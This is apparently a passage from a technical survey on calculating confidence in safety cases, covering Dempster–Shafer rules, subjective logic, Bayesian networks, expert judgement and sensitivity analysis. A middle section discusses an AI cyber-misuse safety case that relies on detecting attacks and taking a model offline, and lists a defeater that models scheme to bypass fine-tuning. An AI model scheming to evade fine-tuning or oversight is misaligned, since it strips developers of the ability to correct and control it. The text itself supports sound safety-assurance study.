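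Ayoub and colleagues' test for rejecting a case compares uncertainty with sufficiency. It is poorly suited to catching adverse evidence, because such evidence adds information and so reduces uncertainty. In the variant with bad operational history, uncertainty about the safety claim falls slightly, from 0.099 to 0.096.

Graydon and Holloway found similar masking in methods by Denney, Pai and Habli, by Duan and colleagues, and by Zeng, Lu and Zhong:

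| Method | Bad news | Effect on the top-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Denney and others | An airspeed probe fails more often than its limit allows | The likeliest rating drops from "high" to "medium" |
| Duan and others | A software test for an X-ray machine fails, despite a stronger proof | Belief drops from 0.94 to 0.90 |
| Zeng and others | Confidence in one of four engine software requirements is very low instead of very high | Belief in the rating "very high" drops from 98.8% to 97.3% |

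The X-ray result may be defensible. The machine also has a timer interlock, and the calculation treats the software and the interlock as alternatives. If either can prevent overexposure alone, a belief of 0.81 in the interlock justifies most of the 0.90. If the claim depends on both, multiplying the two beliefs gives only about 0.40.

The engine example has no such excuse, because the claim is that the software satisfies all four requirements.

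### A hazard list that hardly matters

The Bayesian network that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *A New Approach to Assessment of Confidence in Assurance Cases*, proposed barely moves for a different reason. Confidence in safety fell only from 89.996% to 86.404% when Graydon and Holloway made the hazard list almost certainly incomplete. (They cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, although Bloomfield and Rushby quote the lower figure as 0.01%.)

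The cause is a table that sets how much an incomplete hazard list matters. It matters only if more information about hazards can be obtained, and even then the premises have an 80% chance of being adequate. The published results imply a 20% chance that such information can be obtained, although the printed input is 85%. An incomplete list therefore reduces confidence by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of its value. The assessor has 90% confidence that the system eliminates the known hazards, so confidence in safety can't fall below 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4%. With the printed 85%, the minimum would be 74.7%.

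Zhao and colleagues call this table "very arbitrary" and say that experts should discuss it in practice. Its effect is easier to see in a general formula. Let c be confidence that the list is complete, and q the chance that an incomplete list omits nothing that matters:

confidence in safety = 0.90 × [c + (1 − c) × q]

| Value of q | c = 99.9% | c = 85% | c = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (Zhao and colleagues) | 90.0% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
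| 0.5 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 45.0% |
| 0 (Bloomfield and Rushby) | 89.9% | 76.5% | 0.09% |

The three versions almost agree when the list is nearly certain to be complete, so a worked example with favourable inputs can't reveal the problem. When the list is doubtful, the confidence figure depends almost entirely on q. Values of 0.96 and exactly 0 are both hard to defend if the assessor believes the list is incomplete.

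In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) trace such results to the need to estimate how probable a conclusion is when one of its premises is false. They consider this estimate difficult at best and usually impossible to make reliably. Their method omits it and calculates only a lower limit on belief. They report that the method behaves as expected on Graydon and Holloway's variants.

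A lower limit prevents a failed premise from being hidden, but a limit near zero doesn't mean the system is probably unsafe. Nešić and colleagues also argue that a premise is irrelevant if the conclusion could be true without it. That criterion doesn't suit an argument with separate lines of support, such as testing and static analysis.

### Separating ignorance from disbelief

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. In Dempster–Shafer theory, an assessor can distinguish these cases by leaving some belief uncommitted. Guiochet and colleagues give the example of an indicator light, assigning 0.2 of the belief to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". The belief that the light is on is then 0.2, and the plausibility that it is on is 0.5, which is one minus the belief that it is off.

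Subjective logic, a related system developed by Audun Jøsang, uses belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd and colleagues calculate them from r favourable observations, s adverse ones and a prior weight W, usually 2:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

To get a single figure, the assessor also chooses a base rate a, the probability to use in the absence of evidence:

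expected value = belief + a × uncertainty = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

With a base rate of 0.5, quite different bodies of evidence can have the same expected value:

| Favourable | Adverse | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

More testing would probably change the first two rows a great deal and the last one very little. An assessor who sees only the 0.5 can't tell which situation applies.

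The distinction also matters for the invalid proof. Graydon and Holloway treated the proof mainly as evidence that hazard 20 was not controlled, assigning 0.90 to insufficiency. They note that assigning the 0.90 to uncertainty might have been more appropriate, since a proof of the wrong thing doesn't show that the hazard is uncontrolled. The safety claim's sufficiency is 0.765 either way, but its uncertainty would be 0.137 instead of 0.096. The difference is small because averaging dilutes uncertainty too.

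Missing evidence may not change the confidence figure, even when the method records it. In a worked example by Herd and colleagues, two goals separately support the claim that a hazard has been dealt with, and one of them has no evidence at all. Their rule for independent sources, called cumulative fusion, leaves the other goal's opinion unchanged, as if the goal without evidence weren't in the diagram. That is reasonable for an optional second line of argument. But if the safety plan required a test and nobody can find the results, their absence is suspicious, and the assessor has to enter that suspicion separately.

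The formulas can also treat a success rate as confidence in a claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, assess a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The system found 2,334 cones and missed 106, and they convert these counts into a belief of 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty for doubts about the dataset. Assuming the cones are independent and representative, these results almost prove that the system detects at least 90% of such cones and almost refute the claim that it detects at least 99%. The formulas give a belief of 0.956 for both claims, because that figure is essentially the detection rate.

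Large counts also make later failures hard to see. If the system now misses 20 cones in a row, belief falls only from 0.956 to 0.948, although such a run would be practically impossible if conditions had stayed the same and the misses were independent. Herd and Heinemann avoid this dilution with a rule that immediately shifts belief to disbelief when a monitor detects a violation. They describe the rule as deliberately non-Bayesian. It makes the figure respond promptly, but the chosen operator determines the size of the response without estimating how likely it is that conditions have changed.

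### The effect of the base rate

Ten favourable observations with a prior weight of 2 give a belief of 0.833 and an uncertainty of 0.167. Raising the base rate from 0.5 to 0.9 then increases the expected value from 0.917 to 0.983 and reduces doubt by a factor of five, from 8.3% to 1.7%.

Without adverse observations, doubt is (1 − a)W / (r + W), so it is five times as high for a base rate of 0.5 as for 0.9, however many favourable observations there are. After 1,000 favourable observations, the two figures are 0.10% and 0.02%. Priors in Bayesian updating have a similarly lasting effect. One adverse observation after the first ten favourable ones reduces the ratio to about 1.7, with doubt at 15.4% and 9.2%.

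The base rate can also hide missing evidence. A claim with no evidence has an expected value equal to its base rate, so a base rate of 0.9 gives an untested claim 90% confidence. A reviewer can see the problem only if the assessor also reports the uncertainty, which is 1 here.

### When sources contradict each other

Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their beliefs, discarding the combinations that contradict each other and scaling up the rest to a total of 1. Suppose one source puts 0.99 on "safe" and 0.01 on "unsafe", and another does the opposite:

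- Both support "safe": 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099
- Both support "unsafe": 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
- They contradict each other: 0.9802

The rule discards the last figure, and each of the others becomes 0.5. If the first source instead assigns 0.999 to "safe", the products are 0.00999 and 0.00099, and belief in "safe" rises to about 0.91. If it assigns 0.9999, belief in "safe" rises to 0.99.

This sensitivity follows from the inputs. When the sources leave no belief uncommitted, the rule multiplies odds as Bayes' theorem does from a starting point of 50%. Raising the first source's confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its odds about tenfold. But few assessors could justify choosing one figure over the other, and such strong disagreement between the sources suggests that at least one is unreliable.

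Allowing for the chance that a source is worthless removes most of the sensitivity. If that chance is 10% for each source, we can multiply the source's beliefs by 0.9 and leave 0.1 uncommitted. Raising the first source's original belief in "safe" from 0.99 to 0.999 then raises the combined belief only from 0.476 to 0.497.

When evidence conflicts, cumulative fusion instead adds up the observations on each side. In the X-ray example, the software proof has 95% belief and the failed test 95% disbelief, each with 5% uncertainty. With a prior weight of 2, this is equivalent to 38 favourable and 38 adverse observations. Together they give 49% belief, 49% disbelief and only 3% uncertainty. A weak code inspection that found no problem adds the equivalent of three favourable observations, which raises belief to 51% and lowers disbelief to 47%.

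Counting this way makes sense for estimating how often something succeeds, but for the claim that the software works as intended, one confirmed failure should outweigh any number of inspections that found nothing. Graydon and Holloway suggest that the test might have failed because of an incorrect compiler setting, which neither the proof nor the inspection would reveal. Engineers need to find out why the test failed, and a figure near 50% doesn't help them.

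### Zadeh's objection and the alternative rules

Lotfi Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule uses an example of two doctors diagnosing the same patient. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* presents a version in which each doctor gives 90% to a different disease and 10% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%, although both doctors think it unlikely.

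Other rules keep the 99% of belief that is in conflict, as *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* explains:

| Rule | Treatment of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and scales up the rest | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | Keeps it apart, since the true answer may not be on the list | Tumour 0.01, conflict 0.99 |
| Yager | Turns it into ignorance | Tumour 0.01, any of the three 0.99 |
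| Dubois and Prade | Assigns it to the pairs of diagnoses that clash | Tumour 0.01, either main disease 0.81, each main disease or tumour 0.09 |

Dempster's answer is logical if each doctor has really ruled out the other's main diagnosis, because only the tumour is left. But people who say 0% seldom mean that no evidence could change their minds. If each doctor moves one percentage point from their own main diagnosis to the other's, the probability of a tumour falls from 100% to 36%.

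*DSmT*, a paper in favour of a rival theory, mentions that Haenni also defends Dempster's rule by changing the inputs, but objects that this leaves the original example unresolved. With the original zeros, the rule assigns 100% to the tumour whether each doctor put its probability at 10% or one in a million.

The alternatives also have a weakness when someone needs a single figure. For the two sources that disagree about safety, Yager's rule gives 0.01 to each answer and 0.98 to ignorance, and raising the first source's figure to 0.999 makes almost no difference. However, if an assessor converts this into an expected value, the result depends heavily on the base rate, with a base rate of 0.5 giving 0.50 and a base rate of 0.9 giving 0.89.

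### Checking soundness before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby think that Dempster–Shafer methods try to assess at once whether an argument is sound, whether it survives criticism and how strong it is. Their own procedure resolves defeaters and checks the logic first, so the completed case contains no arguments against itself. Herd and Heinemann's monitors, however, have to handle unfavourable evidence that arrives after the case is complete.

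This procedure handles the clearest failures well. The assessment would stop at the invalid proof for hazard 20, the bad record of hazard 21, the failing airspeed probe and a hazard list with 0.1% confidence in its completeness. Stopping is also right in practice, because each of these problems needs investigation.

The harder cases are subclaims that reviewers might or might not accept. Take the average of 20 subclaims again, with 19 at 95% and one weaker, and suppose that reviewers accept a subclaim as true only if they have at least 70% confidence in it. (Bloomfield and Rushby set no such number.)

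| Confidence in the weak subclaim | Reported average | Highest possible confidence that all 20 are true |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 80% | 94.3% | 80% |
| 70% | 93.8% | 70% |
| 69% | None, because reviewers reject the argument | 69% |

Lowering confidence in the subclaim from 95% to 70% reduces the average by just over one percentage point, but lowering it by one more point removes the overall figure altogether. With the check in place, a small change in confidence matters greatly when it determines whether the subclaim is accepted. Above the cut-off, a weak subclaim still barely lowers the average.

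*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* makes a similar objection to screening out conflicts before using Dempster's rule. With a threshold of 0.70, an assessor would accept the result at a conflict of 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001.

The decision whether to accept a subclaim matters more under some combining rules than others. When confidence in the combined subclaims is multiplied by confidence in a sideclaim, the result falls steadily as the sideclaim weakens. With 90% confidence in the combined subclaims, the result is 76.5% for a sideclaim at 85%, 45% for one at 50%, and 9% for one at 10%. Rejecting the last argument outright changes little for a reader who would never have accepted 9%. When subclaims are averaged, the decision is the only protection against a weak one.

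Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including their own, are not particularly sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They also say that a logical check can't distinguish a subclaim that reviewers barely accept from one they are sure of, and they expect the difference to appear in the confidence figures. A barely accepted subclaim does get a low figure of its own, but it may not noticeably lower the top-level figure.

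Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for soundness is that no credible new information would change the assessment. A claim with 30% doubt seems unlikely to meet this standard, so strict reviewers might reject many subclaims that others would accept. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that before the case is complete, someone also has to accept the defeaters that nobody can resolve. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this if the remaining risk is negligible, which is again a yes-or-no judgement.

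Other methods keep defeaters in the calculation. In an illustration by Barrett and colleagues, refuting a defeater raises confidence in the claim. Diemert's method Certus lets a defeater lower confidence in its parent claim. *Certus* (2025) reports that the program first checks the formulas against 12 rules for how defeaters must behave. This approach avoids the sudden jump at a cut-off. But if a higher step averages the result with 19 strong subclaims, the defeater's effect will again almost vanish.

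An assessor can combine the two approaches by stopping when a failure is confirmed, letting unresolved doubts lower the figure, and reporting confidence in the weakest necessary subclaim next to the top-level result. For the table above, a reader would then see 70% as well as 93.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case.

Reviewers also need to record why they accepted a subclaim or dismissed a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for this, with fields for the reasoning, the assumptions behind it and the potential impact on the argument. If a reviewer dismisses a failed test as a mistake in the test procedure, the entry would give the grounds for that conclusion, which another reviewer could check.

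## How much expert judgements vary and which of them matter

Most of the inputs to a confidence calculation are someone's judgement. Another assessor might give a different number, and so might the same assessor a week later. The effect on the result depends on how much the judgements vary and how sensitive the result is to each one.

### Asking the same person twice

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, measured how consistently people judge a single step of an argument. They split 31 final-year Master's students in information technology, who had attended a two-hour lecture on structured arguments, into three groups, one for each kind of step. Each student received five short arguments. For each argument, the experimenters supplied ten sets of ratings for the subclaims or separate lines of argument, and the student rated the parent claim for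 each set. Each student then repeated ten of these 50 judgements.

A rating has two parts. The first is a decision on a four-level scale from "rejectable" to "acceptable". The second is confidence in that decision, on a six-level scale from "lack of confidence" to "for sure", which here measures how complete the evidence is and not how probable the claim is. (Graydon and Holloway describe a single five-point scale.) The table gives root-mean-square differences between a student's first and second answers, where 1 is the distance between neighbouring levels:

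| Kind of step | Confidence scale | Decision scale |
|---|---|---|
| One line of argument is enough | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Each subclaim covers part of the claim | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Every subclaim is necessary | 0.84 | 0.87 |

So the same student, with the same argument and inputs, typically moved by about one level of confidence. That shift can change a result greatly. If the levels are evenly spaced, "with very high confidence" counts as 0.8 and "with high confidence" as 0.6. If an assessor accepts three necessary subclaims with very high confidence, belief in the parent claim is 0.8³ = 0.51. It falls to 0.6³ = 0.22 if the assessor rates each subclaim one level lower.

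The formulas Cyra and Górski tested differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 levels, about as much as the students differed from themselves. Cyra and Górski regard this as the best result possible with such data. However, they had used the same answers to adjust the spacing of the scales, so some of the agreement came from that adjustment. Graydon and Holloway make this objection, and also doubt that a few students and five example arguments can represent experienced assessors and real safety cases. People in general might also judge such arguments wrongly, and a formula that imitates them would then be wrong too.

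The experiment probably understates how much judgements vary in practice. The analysis left out 7 of the 31 questionnaires, some of them because the answers seemed unreasonable. The students also received ready-made ratings for the subclaims. An assessor of a real system first has to read the evidence and rate it, which adds variation that the experiment did not measure.

### A panel of language models

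Barrett and colleagues wanted estimates that another team could reproduce, and tried to get them from language models. Their safety case on cyber misuse follows a published template for an inability argument, which tries to show that a model isn't capable of causing a certain harm. Developers can test a model on known methods of attack but not on methods nobody has thought of. For those, the argument relies on what happens after release. The developer will detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and no such attack will do more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. The evidence for the damage limit is that no novel attack so far has caused such a loss in the week after its detection. (That leaves out damage before detection, although one of the defeaters in the same safety case is that novel attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks.)

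For the claim about the seven-day response, the product rule gave 21.8% and the sum of doubts gave zero. Both results came from hypothetical inputs chosen for illustration, not expert estimates: 48% for detection, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for taking the model offline. Each input is itself a product. For detection, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60% confidence in the claim given the evidence and 80% in a sideclaim. Including a further sideclaim at 80%, that no time is lost between the steps, brings the number of original inputs to seven and lowers the product to 17%.

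To reach 95% confidence in this small fragment, all seven inputs would have to be about 99.3% under either rule. Few people can tell 99.3% confidence from 98.6%, but an assessor who gave each input 98.6%, allowing twice as much doubt, would get only 90.6% by multiplying.

To produce estimates, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then estimate again. Their panel consisted of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in 40 roles such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure is an average that gives more weight to panellists whose answers changed little from round to round, which can include panellists who ignore everyone else's answers.

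They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities came closer to how often the events actually happened, even though the humans could use months of later news. However, a panel could be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one question from another, simply by giving every question the overall share of "yes" outcomes as its probability, and this panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans. It also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although with 100 questions that could be chance (p = 0.053).

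Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the template would hold, and ran the procedure ten times. Each defeater's results had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points across the runs. Seven of the eight averages lie between 62% and 73%, although they cover doubts as different as serious attacks staying undisclosed (69%) and evaluators under pressure biasing their tasks (66%). The eighth, that models scheme to bypass fine-tuning, averages 19%. A single run could easily put several of the other seven in a different order.

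A small spread shows that the procedure is reproducible, but its answers could still be wrong. All 50 panellists are the same model and share its errors, so more runs would repeat them. The Metaculus test doesn't resolve this, because forecasting questions have outcomes that anyone can check, whereas it is hard to imagine an event that would show whether 71% was a good estimate for "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring". A stronger model might forecast better, but its estimate for a claim like this would be just as hard to check.

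They expect that confidence in a completed version of the safety case could easily drop close to zero under the two rules they used. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending those rules for general use. They see the figures as a way to compare versions of an argument and ask "what if" questions, and report that producing estimates can improve the safety case itself. For now, they would use human experts in a Delphi process, perhaps with help from models. They also recommend common guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI, and having reviewers from outside the company search for defeaters.

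### Random errors and shared optimism

Outside reviewers are valuable because developers who write a safety case for their own system have a reason to want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues list overconfidence, groupthink and several other biases that could push many of their judgements in the same direction.

Suppose a claim depends on 20 independent subclaims and the right confidence in each is 98%. Confidence in the claim is then 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If the assessor is one percentage point too optimistic about every subclaim, the calculated confidence is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. That error halves the doubt in each subclaim and nearly halves the overall doubt, from 33% to 18%.

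Random errors of the same size change the result much less. If each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or too low, most of the errors cancel, and the result typically stays within about 3 points of 67%. When errors are small, the effect of shared optimism grows roughly in proportion to the number of subclaims, while the effect of random errors grows only with the square root of that number.

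Averaging over several assessors therefore helps little if they all share the developer's point of view. A Delphi panel may even hide the problem, because the feedback draws the estimates together whether or not they are approaching the right value. Someone with different incentives is more likely to notice the problem. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review that found a missile defence system was vulnerable to an inadvertent launch. A person involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

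### Varying one input at a time

Checking every judgement this carefully would take too long, and many of them barely affect the result. Sensitivity analysis identifies those that do. Take the drug pump again, with invented figures:

- The list of hazards is complete: h = 90%.
- The pump stops before air can reach the patient: a = 95%.
- The pump never delivers too much of the drug. Tests alone justify t = 90% and formal verification alone justifies v = 80%. Either is enough, and their doubts are independent.

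The top-level claim needs all three, so confidence in it is:

C = h × a × [1 − (1 − t)(1 − v)] = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 83.8%

The assessor now writes down the lowest and highest value of each input that would still be reasonable. Next, the assessor sets one input to its lowest value, leaves the others alone and recalculates, then does the same with its highest value. After repeating this for every input, the assessor sorts the inputs by how far they moved the result:

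| Input | Estimate | Reasonable range | Overall confidence across the range | Overall confidence falls to 80% if the input falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | 90% | 75–97% | 69.8–90.3% | 85.9% |
| Air sensor | 95% | 90–99% | 79.4–87.3% | 90.7% |
| Tests of dose control | 90% | 70–98% | 80.4–85.2% | 67.8% |
| Verification of dose control | 80% | 40–95% | 80.4–85.1% | 35.7% |

A tornado plot shows the fourth column as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. The assessor is least sure about the verification figure, which has a range of 55 points, but varying it moves the result by less than 5 points because the tests support the same claim. The figure for the hazard list has a range of only 22 points, but varying it moves the result by more than 20. A second hazard analysis would therefore be more useful than a long debate about the verification figure.

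The last column works backward from the lowest acceptable result. If that is 80%, a drop of about four points in confidence in the hazard list would be enough to miss it. Confidence in the tests or in verification could fall below its reasonable range without taking the result below 80%, as long as the other inputs stayed the same.

Derivatives give the same information for small changes. The derivative of the result with respect to an input is the number of points by which the result changes for each point of change in the input. For the two rules in this example, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is:

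product: ∂C/∂xᵢ = C / xᵢ

product of doubts: ∂C/∂xᵢ = (1 − C) / (1 − xᵢ)

For the pump, the derivative is 0.93 for the hazard list and 0.88 for the air sensor. For tests and verification, the second formula gives derivatives of 0.2 and 0.1 for the dose claim. Multiplying these by h × a gives 0.17 and 0.09 for the top claim. Each input appears in the formula only once and without powers, so its derivative times its range is exactly the swing in the table. For the hazard list, this is 0.93 × 22 = 20.5 points.

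A derivative alone can be misleading. In a product of confidences, the weakest subclaim has the largest derivative, but in a product of doubts, the strongest line of argument does. Engineers still shouldn't always improve the strongest line, because an extra point of confidence is harder to gain there, and halving the doubt in either of two lines halves their joint doubt. The hazard list and the air sensor have nearly equal derivatives, and the hazard list matters more only because the assessor is less sure about it.

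Barrett and colleagues use a calculation of this kind to decide which defeaters to investigate first. They assume that refuting the doubt about slow detection would raise one input from 60% to 85% and the overall figure from 17% to 25%. Refuting the doubt about whether managers would really take the model offline raises another input from 80% to 90%, and the overall figure only to 20%. They then add each improvement to the probability that the defeater holds and divide by the effort of investigating it, with equal weights:

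detection: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38

taking the model offline: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The effect on confidence contributes little to this score, because the probabilities are about ten times as large as the improvements. Leaving it out gives 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues note this difference in size and advise teams to run a sensitivity analysis on the weights as well.

### Varying several inputs together

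Varying one input at a time can miss the effect of combinations. For the pump, lowering confidence in the tests to 70% reduces overall confidence by 3.4 points, and so does lowering confidence in verification to 40%. Lowering both reduces it by 13.7 points, about twice the sum of the separate losses, because neither line of evidence can make up for the weakness of the other. Overall confidence is 55% with all four inputs at their lowest and 96% with all four at their highest.

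Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. To see what is likely, a program can draw a random value for each input from its range, calculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose that every value within a range is equally likely:

| How the inputs vary | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|
| Independently | about 66–88% |
| All low together or all high together | about 58–94% |

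Both rows use the same ranges for the four inputs. Drawing the inputs independently is the easiest way to program the simulation, but it assumes that the assessor is not generally optimistic or pessimistic. That assumption needs a reason, just as assuming independence between subclaims does.

The average of the independent draws is 77%, well below the original 83.8%, because the ranges extend further below the estimates than above them. An assessor who considers all the values in these ranges equally likely, and the errors independent, should report 77%, because confidence is a probability and already includes the assessor's uncertainty. The range from 66% to 88% shows how far the figure might move if someone examined the inputs more closely.

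### A limit on the effect of one entry

A Bayesian network can contain thousands of probabilities. The usual measure of each one's influence is a derivative, and *The YODO algorithm* describes how to calculate all these derivatives in a single pass.

Chan and Darwiche (2001), in *When Do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a limit that applies to larger changes too. Suppose an assessor changes one entry, the probability of a yes-or-no quantity under a given set of conditions. The log odds of any answer that the network gives then change by no more than the log odds of the entry:

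|change in log odds of the answer| ≤ |change in log odds of the entry|

When an entry rises from 50% to 60%, its odds grow by a factor of 1.5, so the odds of the answer change by a factor of at most 1.5. An answer of 90% must then stay between 85.7% and 93.1%. When an entry rises from 99% to 99.9%, its odds grow about tenfold, and an answer of 90% could end up anywhere between 47% and 98.9%. A small correction near certainty can therefore matter much more than a larger one near 50%.

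The effect is often well below the limit. In the earlier software-testing network, the disputed entry was either 86% or 30%. The odds for those two values differ by a factor of about 14, but the resulting odds that the software is correct after passing its tests differ by a factor of only 2.4.

Chan and Darwiche also wrote a program, SamIam, that works backwards like the last column of the pump table. The user states a condition the answer should meet, and the program finds the smallest change to an entry that would meet it. Chan and Darwiche later extended the search to several entries at once in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*. Reviewers can use such a search to find the judgements a conclusion depends on, but a developer who needs a slightly higher figure could use it to find the easiest numbers to adjust.

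The limit applies to a change in only one entry, so it doesn't restrict the combined effect of general optimism across many entries. It also disappears if an entry changes from exactly 0 or 1, because the change in log odds is then infinite. The most serious gap is that the limit doesn't cover errors in the network's structure, because the analysis in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* starts by "assuming that the network structure is correct".

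For example, a network that omits the specification shared by testing and formal verification has no entry for the chance that the specification is wrong. An assessor could vary every existing entry in turn without discovering this omission or a hazard that nobody listed.

*The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2025) proposes limits expressed as changes in probability instead of odds. They depend on how strongly each table in the network links its quantities. The diameter measures this as the largest difference between any two rows of the table. Suppose a parent claim has 90% confidence if its only subclaim is true and 60% if the subclaim is false. The diameter is 0.3, so a 10-point error in the subclaim moves the parent claim by 3 points. With several such steps in a row, the effect shrinks at each step.

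This kind of damping can make a network tolerant of poor inputs. In 1996, Pradhan and colleagues reported that adding random noise to the probabilities in large medical diagnosis networks only slightly lowered, on average, the probability the networks gave to the correct diagnosis. Later experiments with networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems showed more sensitivity in some cases.

The medical result offers limited reassurance about safety cases. The noise was random, so errors could cancel, but a team's optimism pushes its estimates in one direction. A doctor may also treat a 98% probable diagnosis the same as a 99% one, whereas in a safety case, falling from 99% to 98% confidence doubles the doubt. Tolerance of errors isn't always desirable either. The network in which an incomplete hazard list hardly mattered tolerated large errors about that list because the rows of the table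 linking it to the rest of the argument differed by only 0.04.

### How many judgements a method needs

Graydon and Holloway complained in 2016 that none of the papers they reviewed had any evidence that its method was practical for large arguments. Diemert and Weber have since estimated the work involved. They model an argument as a regular tree with 226 claims and 132 items of evidence, close to the size of published examples, and count the decisions that an assessor has to make, with and without the software defaults described earlier:

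| Method | Decisions without defaults | Decisions with defaults | Hours without defaults | Hours with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (noisy-AND and noisy-OR) | 971 | 480 | 18 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 34 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 94 | 13 |

(The published table gives 270 hours for Certus without defaults, but the stated timings add up to 94.)

The methods require different judgements at each step. In the Bayesian network method, the assessor chooses a rule, a leakage and one link weight for each subclaim. The Dempster–Shafer method needs two numbers for each subclaim, three further choices for each step and two ratings for each item of evidence. Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves, lets assessors write their own rule for a step. In the worst case, they specify a result for every combination of nine belief levels, or 81 decisions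 for two subclaims and 729 for three. With defaults, they usually pick a ready-made rule such as the minimum, which makes Certus the least demanding method instead of the most.

The hours are a rough estimate, based on five minutes for each rating of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step, times that Diemert and Weber say they chose by intuition. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone approved a document, but not to judge a formal proof. The estimate also treats all decisions as equally difficult and doesn't include the lowest and highest values that a sensitivity analysis needs.

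Assessors can limit that extra work by first giving every input the same trial change, such as doubling its doubt, and then working out careful ranges only for the inputs that change the result. They should include default values in the trial, because these still enter the calculation, and when there are hundreds of them, nobody may have considered whether they suit the argument. In their own example, Diemert and Weber set the default leakage in the Bayesian network method to 1, where they presumably meant 0. By their definition, a leakage of 1 would make every noisy-AND parent claim certainly false, however good the evidence.

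## Using confidence figures in decisions

Whether a system is safe enough to use depends on how much harm it may do, and some of that harm comes from the possibility that its safety case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby take a formula for this from guidance by the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the same weighting as in the earlier calculation for the drug pump:

total risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if the argument is wrong

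Suppose a plant has a 1 in a million chance of a serious accident each year if its safety case is right, and a 1 in 100 chance if it is wrong. With 99.9% confidence that the case is right, the overall chance is about 1 in 91,000 a year. With 99% confidence, it is about 1 in 9,900, roughly nine times as high. The increase is this large because most of the risk at both confidence levels comes from the possibility that the case is wrong, which is ten times as likely at 99% confidence.

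The gap between the two risks determines how much a change in confidence matters. If the plant's chance of an accident were only 1 in 100,000 even with a faulty safety case, the same fall in confidence would raise total risk by only 8%. A second safety system that works even if the main argument fails can therefore reduce total risk more than further work on the argument.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to an imagined report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about such an argument nearly always raises the estimate, because although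 a flaw could have made the figure too high, almost any probability is higher than 1 in a billion.

The weakest input is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only 2 in a billion. There is at least some data on how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Confidence calculations have such errors too, like the division by 21 instead of 3 in Graydon and Holloway's example.

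A single value for the risk if the argument is wrong does not indicate which part is wrong, either. Graydon and Holloway show how much this can matter using SERENE, a Bayesian network method that can describe failure frequency separately from severity. They invent two systems with the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities, but the worst failure happens once in a billion times in one system and once in a thousand in the other. The expected harm differs by a factor of about a million, yet the network gives both systems the same result. Similarly, 1% doubt about a drug pump is much more serious if it concerns overdoses than a faint alarm.

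### The worst case behind a confidence figure

Assessors often have no good estimate of how badly a system would perform if a claim about it were false. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, therefore assume the worst, as conservative Bayesian inference does before any testing: the system either fails at exactly the claimed limit or always fails. If an assessor has doubt x about the claim that the probability of failure on demand is below y, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most:

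(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

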